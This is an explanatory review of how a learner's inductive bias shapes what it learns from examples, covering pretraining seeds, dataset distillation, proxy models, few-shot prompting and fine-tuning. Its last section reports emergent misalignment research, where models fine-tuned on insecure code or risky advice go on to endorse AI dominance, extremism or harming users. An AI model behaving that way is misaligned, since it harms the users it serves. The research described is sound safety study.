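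The researchers then used sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to someone with a particular profession, and measured how closely the models' answers correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although the sentences contained enough information to answer without relying on the profession's gender ratio. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to have similar correlations, so fine-tuning had not erased the differences from pretraining.

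This kind of variation also makes it harder to compare methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence medical imaging researchers need to claim that one model outperforms another. Likewise, if one teaching set does better than another on a single trained network, the order might reverse with a new seed.

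### The same fine-tuning examples after different pretraining

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studied how the pretraining seed affects what a model learns from later examples. It used Pythia, a family of open language models that includes ten versions of a model with 160 million weights and ten of a model with 410 million. Versions of the same size differ only in their pretraining seed.

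The researchers invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included a question and answer about which country they lived in. The researchers then tested the model on the same question about the other 160 people, so the model had to combine two facts that appeared only separately in the text.

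All the models received the same examples, with the same fine-tuning seed. Chance accuracy was 0.05, and no model could answer any of the questions before fine-tuning. Afterwards, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger ones.

The range for the smaller models is weak evidence by itself. If the test had one question per person, the scores of ten equally good models would have a range of about 0.11 by chance, which is roughly what Yang and Park found. The larger models' range is about twice what chance would produce. When the researchers fine-tuned two of the larger models again with four seeds each, the average scores were 0.28 and 0.37, close to the original 0.30 and 0.39.

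A larger experiment with small artificial models gives stronger support. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models, identical except for their seeds, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only code names for the cities, never coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to give the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

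Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most models showed little sign of connecting the two groups, although the typical model got 89% right on new questions of the kind it had been taught. The models had nearly the same loss at the end of pretraining. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy on mixed questions. Neither the starting weights nor the order of the data alone explained a model's success, since changing either one often made a successful combination fail.

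Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. They trained two of the worst models to imitate the internal activity of one of the best, and accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the two models to imitate the better model's answers, accuracy stayed at about 0.07, even though their answers on the pretraining text became more like the better model's. Before fine-tuning, the models that could learn the general rule from the examples gave much the same answers as those that could not, so a teacher who only asked questions from the pretraining tasks would have had little chance of telling them apart. A simple readout of internal activity was better than the loss at identifying the models that would generalise, but the top tenth of its ranking included only 7 of the best 15 models.

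## Whether data chosen for one network work for another

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few artificial examples meant to train a network almost as well. It is an unusually direct test of machine teaching because the teacher knows the learner's architecture, its update rule and sometimes its starting weights. Training a different network on the same data then shows how much the examples depend on that knowledge.

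### How dataset distillation works

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, introduced the method, which consists of two nested loops. The inner loop trains the network on the current artificial examples. The outer loop measures the trained network's error on the real data, works out how changing each pixel would affect that error, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. If the network starts with weights θ₀ and takes one training step on the artificial set S, its new weights are

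θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(S, θ₀),

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The outer loop searches for the S that gives θ₁ the lowest loss on the real data. It also adjusts η, so the teacher sets the learning rate instead of having to guess it. The teacher doesn't need to know the target rule, because the real data take its place.

On the MNIST digits, Wang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the 60,000 training images with ten, one per digit. Training on these ten raised the accuracy of a network with known starting weights from 13% to 94%, compared with 99% after training on all 60,000. But such images often looked like random noise, and they did not work well for the same network with different starting weights.

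A small linear learner shows how data chosen for one starting point can fail from another. Suppose it has two weights, the target is (3, 1), and the learner takes one step, adding (value − prediction) × object to its weights. If it starts at (0, 0), the object (3, 1) with the value 1 takes it exactly to the target, even though the example is false (the target gives this object the value 10). The same example takes a learner that starts at (1, 0) to (−5, −2). Two true examples, (1, 0) with the value 3 and (0, 1) with the value 1, would take the learner to the target from any starting point. Wang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a linear learner needs at least as many examples as it has features for one step to reach the target from every starting point.

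A teacher who doesn't know the starting weights can have the outer loop average the loss over many random ones. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, training on 100 artificial images made for one known set of starting weights gave 54% accuracy. Images made for random starting weights gave 37% on average, and 100 random real photographs gave 21%. Not knowing the starting weights therefore lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, even though the teacher still knew the architecture.

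### Tests on other architectures

Trajectory matching, a later method with a different outer loop, adjusts the artificial images until training on them moves the weights to roughly where training on real data would. *Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives results for this method on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, a 500-fold compression. The small convolutional network for which the images were made reached 64.3% accuracy when trained on them, while VGG11 reached 50.3%, ResNet18 46.4% and AlexNet 34.2%.

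Distribution matching, which makes the average features of the artificial images resemble those of real ones, seems to lose less accuracy on a new network. In *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025), its accuracy fell from 48.9% on the original network to 41.2% on ResNet18. However, a new network may learn less from 100 images of any kind, so these drops don't show how much of the loss is due to the examples. Comparing the results with those for random real images helps separate the two effects.

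In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. The teacher again used a small convolutional network. The table gives the average accuracy of the other networks, which were a simple fully connected network, ResNet-18 and ResNet-152. The "spread-out real images" were chosen by K-centers, a method that picks images that differ as much as possible from one another.

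| Training set | 10 per class, original network | 10 per class, other networks | 50 per class, original network | 50 per class, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 18.6% | 10.4% | 34.7% | 21.9% |
| Spread-out real images | 25.0% | 14.4% | 38.6% | 24.9% |
| Distribution matching | 29.2% | 12.4% | 42.3% | 23.6% |
| Trajectory matching | 38.2% | 15.6% | 46.3% | 30.3% |

With ten images per class, trajectory matching beat random images by almost 20 points on the original network but by only 5 on the other networks. With 50 per class, its lead shrank less, from about 12 points to 8. Distribution matching's lead fell to only about 2 points at either size, so the small drop on CIFAR-10 made it look better than it was.

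How well the data transfer also depends on which part of the learner changes. *Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Phased Teacher Models* (2026) tested LoRS, an earlier method that distils pairs of images and captions. Its average score for matching images with captions was 34.3 on the original pair of networks, 26.7 with a different network for captions, and 17.0 with a different network for images.

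These tests can be misleading if another trained network supplies *soft labels*, which give a probability for every class instead of one correct answer. In Dey and colleagues' ImageNet test with soft labels, random real images matched the best distilled set, at 58.1% accuracy with 50 images per class. With ordinary labels, the distilled sets ranged from 8% to 38%, against 29% for random images. The soft labels evidently accounted for most of what the networks learned. In *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025), random images with soft labels also beat several distillation methods on ImageNet and CIFAR, though not on data sets with finer distinctions between classes. The CIFAR-100 results in the table used ordinary labels.

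### Making a distilled set less specific

One remedy is to optimise the example images over a pool of networks. *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* (2024) picks an architecture at random from the pool during the search. The search had trouble converging because each architecture changes the images differently, so the paper used one main network most of the time and limited the others to similar designs. This makes the search easier but gives less reason to expect the images to work for a very different network.

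The experiment with random starting weights gives an idea of how much using a pool of learners can reduce accuracy. It also replaced one known learner with a group, and accuracy fell from 54% to 37%. As with the class teaching dimension, a shared set has to compromise between learners.

Another approach keeps the examples realistic, so that they contain fewer patterns that only one network can use. *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the inputs of a pretrained image generator instead of individual pixels. This improved transfer to new architectures in every setting tested. But the search for these inputs still depends on a particular network, as *DIVER* (2026) points out. *DIVER* instead restores recognisable content to images that another method has already distilled, which improved transfer by amounts ranging from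 marginal to substantial.

Using realistic images can lower accuracy on the original network. Dey and colleagues built sets from patches of real images, which reached 21% on CIFAR-100 with ten images per class, compared with 38% for trajectory matching. They attribute this to the images' low resolution. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, an existing patch method called RDED did much better. With 50 images per class, it beat random images by 10 points on ResNet-18, which had helped choose the patches, and by about 5 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

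A teacher can also change how the new network trains. *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets* (2023) proposes randomly skipping parts of a large network during training and having it imitate a small network that learned well from the distilled set. This does not hurt the original network's performance, since the examples stay the same, but the teacher must control the new network's training.

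Making a new set of examples for each network may not be practical, because a teacher can know a learner completely and still be unable to compute good examples for it. When Dey and colleagues tried trajectory matching with ResNet-18, the loss that the search was meant to reduce barely changed in 10,000 rounds, and accuracy hardly improved. Running the search five times as long didn't help.

### Real images chosen by one network

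A teacher can also use a network to select real examples. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and measured how much higher it scored each image's correct class than the highest-scoring wrong class, averaged over training. To build sets of ten images per class, they discarded the hardest 90% of images by this measure, then sampled across the remaining levels of difficulty.

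With ordinary labels, a new ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 18.9% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for random images and 15.6% for the best of seven distillation methods. A ResNet-50 trained on the same images reached 17.3%, compared with 6.5% for random images and 12.5% for the best distillation method. The selected images kept their full lead over random ones even though ResNet-50 was not used to choose them, but the two networks are closely related.

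Mittal and colleagues also tried Swin and ViT, which have quite different architectures, using soft labels from a ResNet-18. The selected images still beat random ones by 2.5 to 3.3 points with ten images per class. FADRM+, a method that optimises images using trained classifiers, had beaten random images by 1.4 points on ResNet-18 but did about 4 points worse than random images on both Swin and ViT.

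Selecting the hardest images would have been a mistake even if the network had stayed the same. In tests by Dey and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached 7% accuracy when trained on the 50 hardest images per class and 29% when trained on random ones. Examples near the boundary are efficient for teaching a learner that considers only thresholds, but a network learns little about ordinary images from a small set of unusual ones. Mittal and colleagues add that the hardest images are often mislabeled.

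Real examples can fail to transfer too. In active learning, a model repeatedly picks which examples to have labelled, often those it is least sure about. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) found that an LSTM, an older kind of language network, performed worse when trained on texts picked by either of two other models than when trained on random texts. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) studied pretrained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and found that sets picked by one were generally suitable for another. The paper links successful transfer to how similarly the two models pick examples.

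### Ranking text collections with small models

Developers of language models face a related problem when they choose training text. Testing every option on a large model would cost too much, so they train small *proxy models* and assume the text that works best for these will also work best for the large one.

This assumption is often correct. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten kinds of text. The losses of models with 57 million weights correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computing to train. The correlation was sometimes strong even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing. Models with 40 million weights, trained with 370 times less computing than the large ones, predicted the large models' results poorly on two of six tests, both involving question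 answering.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 text collections as training data. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that was better for models with 150 million weights was also better for a model with a billion. Guessing would be right half the time. Results on some tests were much harder to predict than on others. Predictions from small models were often better when they were based on the probability the models assigned to the correct answer instead of the number of correct answers.

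The proxy's training settings can change the result, however. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million weights on each of two versions of a web text collection, one with repeated passages removed more strictly. The original version produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

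They explain this with a single training step, which changes the loss on new text by approximately

−ηa + η²b/2.

Here a measures how well the step's direction suits the new text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose a is 1 and b is 8 for one collection, while a is 0.9 and b is 4 for another. The first collection lowers the loss more if η is below 0.05, and the second does if η is above 0.05.

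Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 collections, using three proxies with 70 to 125 million weights and a larger model whose settings they tuned separately for each collection. At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the proxies' rankings of the collections and the larger model's was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. At the lower rates it rose above 0.92. The proxies learn less at these rates, but the teacher only needs them to rank the collections. *DataDecide* used preset settings at each size, so its figure of 80% may not apply when developers tune the large model for each collection.

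None of these large models had more than about a billion weights, and Wang, Wu and colleagues studied only training that uses each text once. When texts are repeated, a ranking can reverse between models much closer in size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating text from Wikipedia 36 times was better than 24 times for a model with 35 million weights, but worse for one with 80 million. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed this, because measurements at one size don't show how the effect of repetition changes with size.

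The proportions in which developers mix data sources seem to transfer more easily. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used 512 models with a million weights each to predict how mixtures would rank. The predicted order largely held for models with 60 million and a billion weights, though the billion-weight result is less certain because the test included only 64 mixtures. A simple formula that adds up each source's separate effect recovered most of the order.

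### Whether smaller sets depend more on the learner

Changing the network should matter more when there are fewer examples, because more rules fit them and the learner's bias has more influence on the result. The CIFAR-100 results support this for trajectory matching. With ten images per class, its accuracy was 2.05 times that of random images on the original network and 1.5 times on the others. With 50 per class, the ratio was 1.34 on the original network and 1.39 on the others, so changing the network no longer reduced the relative advantage. Dey and colleagues found the same pattern on TinyImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs.

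But how the teacher compresses the data seems to affect transfer at least as much as the degree of compression. At both sizes, distribution matching lost most of its relative advantage, while the spread-out real images kept theirs. The ten images per class that Mittal and colleagues selected for ImageNet also kept their lead on ResNet-50, even though they make up less than 1% of the full data set. Adjusting every pixel to suit one network gives the teacher far more ways to exploit that network's peculiarities than selecting real images does. The results for active learning and for Swin and ViT suggest that the similarity of the two learners also matters.

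A set that depends heavily on its learner may still be the best available for other learners. With ten images per class on CIFAR-100, trajectory matching beat the spread-out real images by 13 points on the original network and by only about 1 point on the others. On ImageNet, where trajectory matching is impractical, the selected real images did better than the distilled ones on both ResNets.

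## Few-shot examples for language models

A user can teach a language model a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples do not change the model's weights and affect only the answers that follow them. This is called in-context learning, and its success depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a language model uses the examples in its prompt as evidence about the task. Documents in the pretraining text tend to keep to one subject and style, so a model that predicts text well has to infer the kind of document from its opening. On this account, the model infers the hidden task behind a prompt's examples in the same way. The tasks it learned in pretraining are its hypothesis class, and the probability it gives each one before seeing any examples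 is its prior.

Nobody can determine this prior by inspecting the model's weights. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) estimated GPT-4's prior by running long chains of prompts, in which each answer became the data for the next prompt. If the model is a Bayesian learner, the chain eventually produces each answer with a frequency that matches its prior probability. Real models satisfy this assumption only roughly.

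### What one example can tell the model

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the Bayesian account with arithmetic modulo 17, where counting returns to 0 after 16. The learner sees pairs of numbers, each with a result, and has to work out whether the rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits all three rules, so repeating it would not help the learner choose between them. The example "2 and 3 give 5" fits only addition, because subtraction gives 16 and multiplication gives 6.

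In their set-up, each example shows the correct result with probability 0.95 and otherwise shows one of the 16 other numbers at random. A result of 5 is therefore 304 times as likely under addition as under either rival. If the learner favoured subtraction over addition by 1,000 to 1, this example would reduce the odds to about 3 to 1, and a second such example would put addition ahead by about 92 to 1.

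Tong and colleagues proved that, once the number of examples N is large enough, the error in the model's predicted probabilities is at most

βe^(−αN) + ε.

The rate α depends on the rival that the examples distinguish least from the target. The prior affects only β, so a prior that strongly disfavors the target increases the number of examples needed but doesn't prevent learning unless it gives the target zero weight. The last term, ε, is the model's departure from ideal Bayesian inference, and more examples don't necessarily reduce it.

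This departure can be large. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on the arithmetic task and tested them with examples that all separated the three rules. After one example, the transformers' error was 50%, while an ideal learner with no initial preference would have had an error of about 4%. After eight examples, the transformers' error fell to 6%. When only a quarter of the examples separated the rules, their error after eight was still 45%.

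### Examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which of two rules a model tends to follow. They gave it examples that fit both rules, then cases where the rules disagree. For example, positive film reviews might be labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could depend on sentiment or on subject. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows which rule it followed.

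Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight with each label. The researchers used the labels 0 and 1 because words such as "positive" would have revealed the rule. They counted how often the model followed each rule on 1,200 test cases and averaged the results over three random sets of examples. A score of 50% meant the model had no overall preference.

They tested two versions of GPT-3, the original and one that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Both strongly preferred to classify reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length, the final punctuation mark or whether the review contained the word "food". But the two versions differed on tasks that involve comparing two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The original tended to rely on superficial features, such as whether the texts shared words, while the instruction-trained version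 usually relied on meaning. Neither showed a clear preference between classifying comments by toxicity and classifying them by, for example, which religion they mentioned.

The same 16 examples could therefore teach one rule to the original model and another to its successor. A teacher who had tested only one model would have assumed the wrong preference order for the other.

### Preferences of more recent models

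*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 psychology experiments. In one, the number game, a player sees a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judges whether another number is likely to come next. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 saw 15, 39 and 35, and all accepted 41 in all ten runs because all the numbers were odd. Only two of 11 people accepted it. Wu and colleagues explain that people also consider groups of similar numbers, such as those in the teens and thirties.

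This case shows how a teacher could go wrong by assuming that a model generalises as a person would. A teacher who had numbers in the teens and thirties in mind would need to add an example such as 36 to rule out "odd numbers". The case doesn't show how common such disagreements are, because it was chosen for how strongly the models and people disagreed.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same game to o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, with 255 sets of examples. After seeing only one number, o1-mini rarely accepted any other, while people accepted both nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property, such as being multiples of 5. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the answers and estimated that o1-mini placed all of its prior weight on mathematical rules, compared with 90% for people.

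However, the model that best fitted o1-mini had no prior. It chose the set most likely to have produced the examples, assuming that they were random draws. This rule favours small sets, and after a single number it selects the set containing only that number. The newer models must have done something else with 15, 39 and 35, because the interval from 15 to 39 is smaller than the set of odd numbers up to 100 and leaves out 41. A preference measured on one model may therefore not hold for another, and the Bayesian account may not fit every model equally well.

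Examples can shift some of a language model's preferences more easily than others. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier finding that GPT-3 expects one quantity to rise with another, but that examples can change this expectation. The usual meaning of a label is harder to shift. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models received example reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped. They followed the swapped labels on about 52% of new reviews, roughly what guessing would give. (The paper also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the swapped one, but no answer could, since the two labels are always different.) *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to adopt swapped labels than to adopt a persona.

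### The same prompts at successive points in training

A model's preference can also change during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with public checkpoints.

One prompt contained 32 simple arithmetic problems whose answers, in order, were 1, 2, 3 and so on. These examples fit two rules, "solve the problem" and "add one to the previous answer". The model then had to answer a question such as 68 − 62, for which the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 33. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At 2.19 trillion tokens it was never right, and at 2.21 trillion it was right 81.7% of the time. Each increase added only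 about 1% to its training text.

The study used six kinds of test, each with a tempting wrong answer.

| What the prompt contains | Question | Tempting answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with swapped labels | Label for a positive review | Positive | Negative |
| Equations that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
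| Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | No | Yes |
| No examples | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 100 minor facts about an unnamed person | Who is your doctor? | None defined | The real doctor's name |

Sudden swings appeared in all six tests. In the last test, the facts described Hitler, and from 2 trillion tokens onwards OLMo3-32B gave his name about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Wen and colleagues also found swings in what checkpoints learned from fine-tuning.

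The researchers considered several ordinary explanations for the swings. The models' accuracy on ten standard datasets, including mathematical word problems, stayed steady throughout, which is evidence against general instability. Trouble with the answer format was also unlikely, because all but the last test compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers instead of grading generated text. The probabilities themselves jumped, so the swings were not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong.

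One further training step barely changed the probabilities, even with a large learning rate, so the swings probably didn't come from individual steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Too little training couldn't explain them, because the models had seen at least nine times as much text as a common rule recommends for their size. The text was in random order, so the material didn't change by design between checkpoints.

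Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow patterns learned early in training, and that recent text determines which the model uses. To test the influence of the text, they continued training one checkpoint on data from periods that had favoured either the sums or the counting pattern. The model's behaviour settled in the chosen direction, whereas with randomly chosen text it kept fluctuating. This is good evidence that the text matters, but it doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason.

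Larger models gave the intended answer more often. OLMo3-7B scored close to zero on one letter-counting test throughout training, while OLMo3-32B often succeeded on tests of this kind before suddenly failing again. On harder tasks, the large models also swung between success and failure. But they had no clear advantage over smaller models that had used the same amount of compute, since a larger model uses more compute per token.

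A checkpoint's preference on one dataset was often a poor predictor of its preference on another. With swapped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and near zero between sentiment and topic tasks. Measures of the model's internal complexity were also weak predictors of success. Even when the researchers picked the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with success were between 0.35 and 0.56, and a random measure reached 0.4 when they picked its best layer too.

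These prompts were deliberately tempting, and all the checkpoints came from pretraining. The swings may be smaller in released models because developers train them further. But the results show that a model can keep its ability to do a task while its choice between two rules reverses, and that standard benchmarks may not detect this.

### Mistakes in checking the examples

A model may also miss the right rule because it misjudges whether the examples fit. GPT-5-nano did this when Telle and colleagues used single numbers to teach it the divisors 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Their PAC standard requires the learner, with probability at least p, to pick a rule that matches the target on at least a fraction q of the objects. This standard suits what they call teaching for identification, in which the learner only has to name the rule and someone else applies it without mistakes.

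In teaching for employment, the learner itself applies the rule, and q is the required probability that its answer on a random object matches the target. If the learner makes a mistake in one check out of ten, its answers match the target with probability 0.9 even when it has picked the right rule. A teacher who requires q = 0.95 can therefore succeed at identification but not at employment, whatever examples the prompt contains.

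A teacher who knows what mistakes the learner makes can avoid examples that the learner finds hard to check. Telle and colleagues used the error rates they had measured for GPT-5-nano to choose, for each target, the number that the model was least likely to wrongly judge as fitting a rival. They chose 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34, and the model named the wrong divisor at most 2% of the time. But measuring the error rates had taken 100,000 questions.

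The same method did badly when the model had to combine two examples. To teach the divisor 17, for example, the teacher labelled 357 "yes" and 672 "no". Both numbers are multiples of 7, so the "no" rules out 7 and leaves only 17. The model answered wrongly all 100 times. For the other four divisors, the error rate with the chosen pairs ranged from 39% to 78%, compared with 80% for guessing among the five. Choosing examples that are easier to check is therefore not enough if the learner also has trouble drawing the conclusion from them.

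Stronger models almost never make mistakes in checking these divisors. If a model gets a rule this simple wrong, the cause is more likely a bias toward another rule than an error in checking the examples.

### What a prompt writer can do

The most direct remedy is to include examples on which the rival rules disagree. Tong and colleagues tested this with two Qwen models, which had to complete pairs such as a country and a sport. The prompts drew on either ten pairs that fitted several plausible rules or ten that pointed more clearly to the intended one. Going from two clear pairs to eight raised the larger model's accuracy from 42% to 60%. With ambiguous pairs, it fell from 27% to 20%. Accuracy was also 17 to 23 percentage points higher with clear pairs when the task was to match companies with people. With only ten pairs of each kind, though, part of the difference may be due to the particular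 pairs.

Si and colleagues compared separating examples with other remedies. They replaced half of the 16 ambiguous examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. They also tried meaningful words as labels, stating the rule in an instruction, and adding a sentence to each example to explain its label. The table shows how often the two versions of GPT-3 followed the intended rule when that rule was the less usual one, such as labelling reviews by their length.

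| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| With meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| With an instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| With explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| With separating examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

A consistent learner choosing between the two rules would have scored 100% with separating examples, because each example contradicts the unintended rule. The instruction-trained model still followed the intended rule only about half the time, and explanations worked better. Results also varied greatly between rules. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, meaningful labels raised the model's use of the text's genre from 29% to 95%. When the intended rule was whether the sentences shared the same words, no remedy raised the score above 52%.

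These scores don't show whether the model was strongly biased toward another rule or had trouble checking for shared words. A prompt writer can find out by asking the model whether particular examples fit the rule, as Telle and colleagues did with divisors. If it answers correctly, more separating examples may overcome its bias. Otherwise, the writer needs examples that are easier to check, or a more capable model.

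Stating the rule is usually less work than finding separating examples. It didn't help the original GPT-3, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, but current assistants are, and they probably respond to a stated rule much better than either model in the table. Words can be ambiguous too, though. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions with more than one reasonable reading and collected ten programs for each. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically, so a user who relied on agreement between attempts would have wrongly concluded that the descriptions were clear.

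Wu and colleagues also found that repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. The variation was about 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. Asking the same model again is therefore a weak test of whether a prompt is ambiguous. Asking it about a case where two readings of the prompt give different answers is a better test, if the writer has thought of both readings.

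Combining instructions with examples helps only if the two agree. Tong and colleagues gave the Qwen models addition problems whose examples used a multiplication sign. When every example used the same wrong sign, the models' confidence in the correct sum recovered as the number of examples grew. When the signs varied between examples, it stayed low and erratic. A possible explanation from their theory is that repeating one misleading instruction creates a fixed handicap that good examples can outweigh, while each new misleading instruction adds to it.

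The writer should also test the prompt again whenever the model changes. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models strings of symbols from an artificial grammar and tested whether the models could tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. How well the models learned from examples in the prompt depended on their size and family, and even on which symbols the grammar used.

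Fine-tuning on the same strings gave more uniform results across models and symbols than putting them in the prompt. The two methods led a model to assign similar probabilities to strings while it had only partly learned the grammar, but the probabilities diverged as it learned more. A model's preferences when examples are in its prompt may therefore not predict what it will learn from fine-tuning on them.

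## Fine-tuning language models on examples of the wanted behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects outlast the prompt. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, partly by training it on sample answers of the kind they want. They can't write a sample for every request, so they depend on the model to extend the ones it has seen in the right way. What is known about learners' biases suggests an argument that this method is fragile:

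1. A set of examples fits many behaviours, which agree on the examples and differ elsewhere.
2. The model's inductive bias determines which of these behaviours it learns.
3. Developers know that bias only in part.
4. So developers can't foresee how the model will behave away from the examples.

The first premise is hardly in doubt for a learner that can fit almost any labels, but the premises don't fully support the conclusion. A teacher who is sure of only part of a learner's preference order can still choose good examples, and a developer who partly knows a model's bias may still predict much of what it will do. How strong the argument is therefore depends on how good such predictions are.

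### Narrow examples with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the argument is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe the original case, in which a model fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny. Wen and colleagues give a sample of such code, a function that copies a file and lets every user of the computer change the copy. One of their test questions, unrelated to code, was "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?"

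Training examples of insecure code fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code, but otherwise help the user" and the broad rule "harm the user". Models seem able to learn either. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study that taught a model a narrow form of misalignment by penalising changes to the original model's output probabilities. Without a penalty like this, models tend to learn the broad rule.

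Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to make a model learn a narrower rule by changing only the learning-rate schedule. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with five kinds of schedule. No schedule produced a model that had learned the examples equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. The preference for the broad rule therefore seems fairly stable, at least for this model and these examples.

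The examples don't have to be harmful to cause some misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the highest-rated answers caused some misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones.

Askin and colleagues studied how far misalignment spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and wrote 4,100 training prompts for each of the 12 combinations. They then fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers from each combination and tested it on all 12. Another language model scored the answers, which counted as misaligned only if they were harmful and coherent.

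Misalignment spread more easily to other subjects than to other tasks. A model trained on bad tutoring in one subject was likely to tutor badly in the others, but less likely to write bad critiques. Training on bad advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because both tasks involve telling the user what to do. Some prompts also leave more room for harm than others. A question about a risky investment allows a plausible but dangerous answer, while a harmful summary of a passage of mathematics is hard to write without making it incoherent.

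The researchers repeated the test in an artificial language, where they could control what the model had seen in pretraining. Every task had two coherent answers. In one task, the prompt was a sequence of steps, and the answer could be the last step or the first. They pretrained a small model, trained it to give one kind of answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on the other kind for one task in one domain. These examples fit at least three rules: switch only for this task in this domain, switch for this task in every domain, or switch everywhere.

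How often the switch spread to other domains depended on the pretraining data. On the hardest task, the model switched in other domains about 7% of the time when 32.5% of its pretraining data used the second kind of answer, and about 15% of the time when all of it did. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. The same fine-tuning examples can therefore teach different rules to models with the same architecture, as the second premise implies.

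### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

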